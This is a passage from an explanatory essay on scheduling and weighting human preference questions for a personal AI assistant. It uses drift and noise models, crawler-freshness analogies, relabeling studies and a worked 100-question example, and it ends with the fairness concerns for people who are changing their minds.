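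It is also unclear whether the method worked by identifying reliable people. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, had no annotator IDs, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgments as if it were one person, and most scores still improved. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, so someone who firmly and consistently disagrees with the majority counts as unreliable. Reliability in this sense is different from the stability that retests measure.

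Zhang and colleagues weight people by how consistently they repeat their own answers, but they use the weights to combine benchmark results, not to train a model. Weighting people by their stability when training a model is therefore still a reasonable idea that has not been tested directly.

### Preferences that wander without limit

A simple model can suggest how to divide questions between regions. The two derivations below are illustrations, because nobody has measured how individual preferences about AI replies change over time.

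Suppose Noor rates how much she prefers one style to another, and her true preference drifts in small random steps with no usual level to return to. Let $v$ be the variance of this drift per week, $s$ the noise variance of one rating, and $f$ the number of questions per week.

1. Between two questions, her preference drifts by a variance of $v/f$. When this is small compared with the noise, the Kalman filter described earlier gives each new rating a weight of about $\sqrt{v/(fs)}$. The average squared error of the estimate settles near $s$ times that weight, or $\sqrt{vs/f}$.
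2. Each question also costs some of Noor's patience. If we call that cost $c$, the developers want to minimize $\sqrt{vs/f} + cf$.
3. The minimum is where one more question would reduce the error by exactly what it costs:

$$f = \frac{(vs)^{1/3}}{(2c)^{2/3}}$$

The best question rate is therefore proportional to the cube root of the product of drift variance and noise variance. If one region has eight times the drift variance of another and the same noise, it should get only twice as many questions, because returns diminish: halving the error takes four times as many questions. If the total number of questions is fixed, the developers can divide them between regions in proportion to these cube roots without having to quantify Noor's patience.

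The formula also shows why training weights and question rates can move in opposite directions. If a region's noise variance is eight times as high and its drift is the same, the region should again get twice as many questions, but each answer should get only a quarter of the weight.

The cube root also limits the effect of estimation errors. If the developers overestimate the drift variance by a factor of two, they ask only 26% too many questions. The rule can account for how often the assistant relies on a preference. If the assistant uses one preference eight times as often as another, the rule assigns it four times as many questions.

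### Preferences that return to a usual level

Other preferences vary around a fixed level. Noor may like a little humor in replies on most days, more on good days and none on bad ones. Suppose the developers know her usual level, and her preference varies around it with variance $V$. The correlation between her preference now and her preference $t$ weeks later is $e^{-kt}$, where a higher $k$ means her preference returns to its usual level faster.

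If she answers a question today, the answer reduces the squared error $t$ weeks later by:

$$\frac{V^2}{V+s} \, e^{-2kt}$$

Adding up this reduction over all later times gives the total value of the answer:

$$\frac{V^2}{2k(V+s)}$$

The value of one answer is therefore inversely proportional to the speed of return. Suppose $V$ and $s$ are both 1. If $k$ is 0.1, the correlation is 90% after a week, and the answer is worth 2.5. If $k$ is 7, the correlation falls to 37% after one day, and the answer is worth 0.036.

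But at either speed, an answer given just before the assistant writes a reply halves the expected squared error for that reply. So in a very volatile region, the assistant may do better to store few answers and ask when it needs one, for instance whether Noor wants this particular toast to be funny. It would use the stored answers mainly to learn her usual level.

A preference that wanders and one that returns to its usual level should be asked about on different schedules, but they can look the same in a short record. Developers would need widely spaced answers to tell them apart. As the gap between ratings grows, the correlation between them keeps falling toward zero if the preference returns quickly to its usual level, while a wandering preference moves further and further from where it started. In the survey panels, temporary changes were far more common than lasting ones, at least for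 familiar social and political questions.

### How often to revisit a changing web page

Search engines have a similar problem. They store copies of web pages and have to decide how often to revisit each one. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) traces a standard solution to Cho and Garcia-Molina, who assumed that pages change at random times but at steady average rates. A stored copy is fresh until the page changes. If a page changes $\lambda$ times a day on average and the search engine visits it $f$ times a day at even intervals, the copy is fresh for this share of the time:

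$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda/f}}{\lambda/f}$$

Suppose there are five pages, and the search engine can make five visits a day in total. The best schedule is:

| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of visits per day | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |

The best schedule never visits the page that changes most often, because a new copy would soon be out of date and visiting a different page keeps more copies fresh on average. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that visiting pages in proportion to how often they change never keeps more copies fresh on average than visiting all pages equally often. In a calculation based on how often real pages changed, proportional visits kept 12% of copies fresh, equal visits 57% and the best schedule 62%.

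The same formula applies to Noor's taste in humor if the assistant knows her usual level and uses only her latest answer. With $\lambda$ equal to $2k$, it gives the share of an answer's initial benefit that remains, averaged over the time until the next question. The harm from an old answer or copy is limited in both problems, because an outdated copy is no more wrong after a year than after an hour, and an old answer about humor is at worst useless.

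When a preference wanders, the error in its estimate keeps growing, so ignoring the fastest-changing region would lead to large errors. A closer comparison is a search engine that minimizes how long its copies of pages have been out of date. The page that changes five times a day then gets the most visits, but its 1.09 visits a day are only slightly more than the 0.84 for the page that changes once a day.

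Search engines can also use signs that a page has changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm* argues that assuming these signs are always right is too optimistic, and extends the model to noisy ones. Life events are noisy signs of preference change, since most of them seem to leave most preferences unchanged. If Noor mentions that a friend has stopped speaking to her, that is a better reason to ask about the style of her messages than to change it without asking.

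### Repeating an old comparison or asking a new one

After choosing a region, the developers can show Noor a pair she has already judged or a new one. Machine learning researchers have studied a similar choice in labeling data, such as naming the object in a photograph. In *ActiveLab*, Goh and Mueller (2023) estimate how likely each item's current label is to be correct, then collect the next label for the item with the lowest estimate. The estimate is a weighted average of the model's prediction, the labels people have given and an even split between the possible labels.

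Suppose there are two possible labels, people are right 80% of the time, and all parts of the average count equally. The model is 90% confident about a new, unlabeled photograph, so its estimate is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.70. The model is just as confident about an old photograph with one label. If that label matches the prediction, the estimate is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.73, and the new photograph gets the next label. If the label contradicts the prediction, the estimate falls to (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.53, and it is better to check the old photograph again.

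Goh and Mueller point out that correcting existing labels can improve a model more than adding new items with noisy labels. Their method gives less priority to items that already have many conflicting labels, because one more label is unlikely to settle them. This also makes sense for pairs where Noor has no preference.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same expert again can reduce errors much as asking several people does. Choosing which labels to recheck also works better than rechecking at random. But both methods assume each item has a correct label that doesn't change. If Noor contradicts an answer she gave last year, averaging the two answers may combine an old preference with a new one. The errors also have to be independent, and they won't be if she remembers what she said.

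New pairs usually give a better estimate of her average preference in a region than repeats do. Suppose real differences between pairs and the noise in each answer both have a variance of 1. The average of 20 new pairs then has a variance of 0.10, while the average of 10 pairs that she judges twice has a variance of 0.15. Repeats are still necessary to measure how much of the variation is noise.

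### Dividing 100 questions

Suppose Noor will answer 100 questions over 50 weeks, and the developers have divided her preferences into three regions. Her taste for sources in factual answers drifts slowly, with a variance of 0.01 a week, and her taste in messages to friends drifts faster, at 0.08 a week. Her taste for humor changes with her mood and has a $k$ of 7. The noise in all her ratings has a variance of 1, as does the movement in her taste for humor.

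The developers first set aside 20 of Noor's 100 questions for hidden repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per item, so repeating 5% gives each annotator 100 repeats and adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeating 5% of Noor's questions would give her only five repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 per person, so the developers use a larger share.

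The developers should choose the repeats at random from all three regions. If they repeated only the questions whose answers they expected to change, they would miss any changes elsewhere. Even with 20 repeats, they couldn't measure the noise in each region separately, so they would have to estimate the drift and noise variances mainly from other users' data.

They then use ten questions on humor, spread over the year, to learn Noor's usual level. This leaves 70 for sources and messages. The drift variance for messages is eight times that for sources, so the cube-root rule gives messages twice as many questions. The table uses the error formula above to compare this split with two others.

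| Rule | Questions about sources | Questions about messages | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 35 | 35 | 0.46 |
| In proportion to the cube root of drift | 23 | 47 | 0.44 |
| In proportion to drift | 8 | 62 | 0.51 |

Equal shares are only 4% worse than the best division, while shares proportional to drift are 15% worse. As with web pages, ignoring differences in drift is safer than following them too closely. Developers who have only rough estimates of drift could reasonably start with equal shares.

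At the best division, one more question about sources or messages is worth about 0.16, compared with 0.036 for a stored answer about a passing mood. The developers should therefore ask about humor only when the assistant is about to write something that might be funny. Those questions also take Noor's time, so they should be rare and easy to skip.

If Noor starts using the assistant for something new, such as managing her calendar, her preferences for that task will still be forming. The drift formula doesn't cover this case. The developers could save some questions until she has tried a few ways of working, perhaps by asking fewer in the region about sources.

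### Collecting judgments after people have used a reply

People usually rate a reply before they find out how useful it is. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a conversation with a chatbot and again after a later email that may be related. The email must be on the same topic and share enough words with the conversation. For example, if someone asks for travel advice, a booking confirmation might prompt the second rating.

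Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and people rated 71 of them again an average of 44 hours later. Trust ratings fell for 32 of these conversations and rose for 8. The overall fall was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers tested five qualities. If the tests were independent, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about a fifth of the time.

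Participants rated conversations again only after a triggering email, so the study can't separate the effect of events from noise in their answers or the passage of time. High ratings on a five-point scale also have more room to fall than to rise. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight may have influenced the later ratings and that the prompts may have made people more critical. A future study could ask for some second ratings at random times for comparison.

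A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a changed preference. One participant passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the employer had repealed the policy. The participant presumably wanted accurate information both before and after learning that the reply was wrong. In such cases, developers should correct the rating of that reply rather than discount everything the person said earlier. The extension doesn't specify which rating to train on.

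*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for larger efforts of this kind, with measures of how people's behavior changes, datasets that follow conversations over long periods, and training methods that use both. It notes that controlled trials can show what caused a change but lose participants over time, and that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Long records of conversations also create privacy risks. The browser extension reduces these risks by keeping people's browsing history on their own computers and asking before it shares the part between the two ratings.

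### People who are reconsidering

The main objection to weighting answers by stability is that it gives less influence to people who are changing their minds. Someone who has never questioned their view answers consistently and gets full weight, while someone who is thinking hard about the same issue contradicts their earlier answers and gets less, perhaps just when they have learned something that others haven't. In a shared reward model, people with settled views then have more say in how the assistant behaves for everyone. The weighting may also push harm ratings up, since the raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues classed as inconsistent gave lower ones.

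*NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) addresses a related problem with a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. Models trained on the resulting data did significantly better than models trained on conventionally combined labels. The method can protect a minority whose members agree with one another, but it offers less protection to someone like Noor, whose current view may differ from her own past answers and from everyone else's.

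A better reply is that developers can give someone's answers less weight while asking them more questions. Under the cube-root rule, noisier answers each count for less, but the person giving them is asked more often. The developers can raise the weight again once new answers agree with one another, so someone who reconsiders loses influence only temporarily. They can also keep each person's total weight constant, so that lowering the weight of Noor's answers about messages raises the weight of her answers about sources.

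This reply depends on developers asking the extra questions and on people having time to answer them. It also works better for a personal assistant, which can keep learning, than for a shared reward model that developers train once. If they finish training while Noor is still making up her mind, that version will reflect other people's preferences in place of her later answers.
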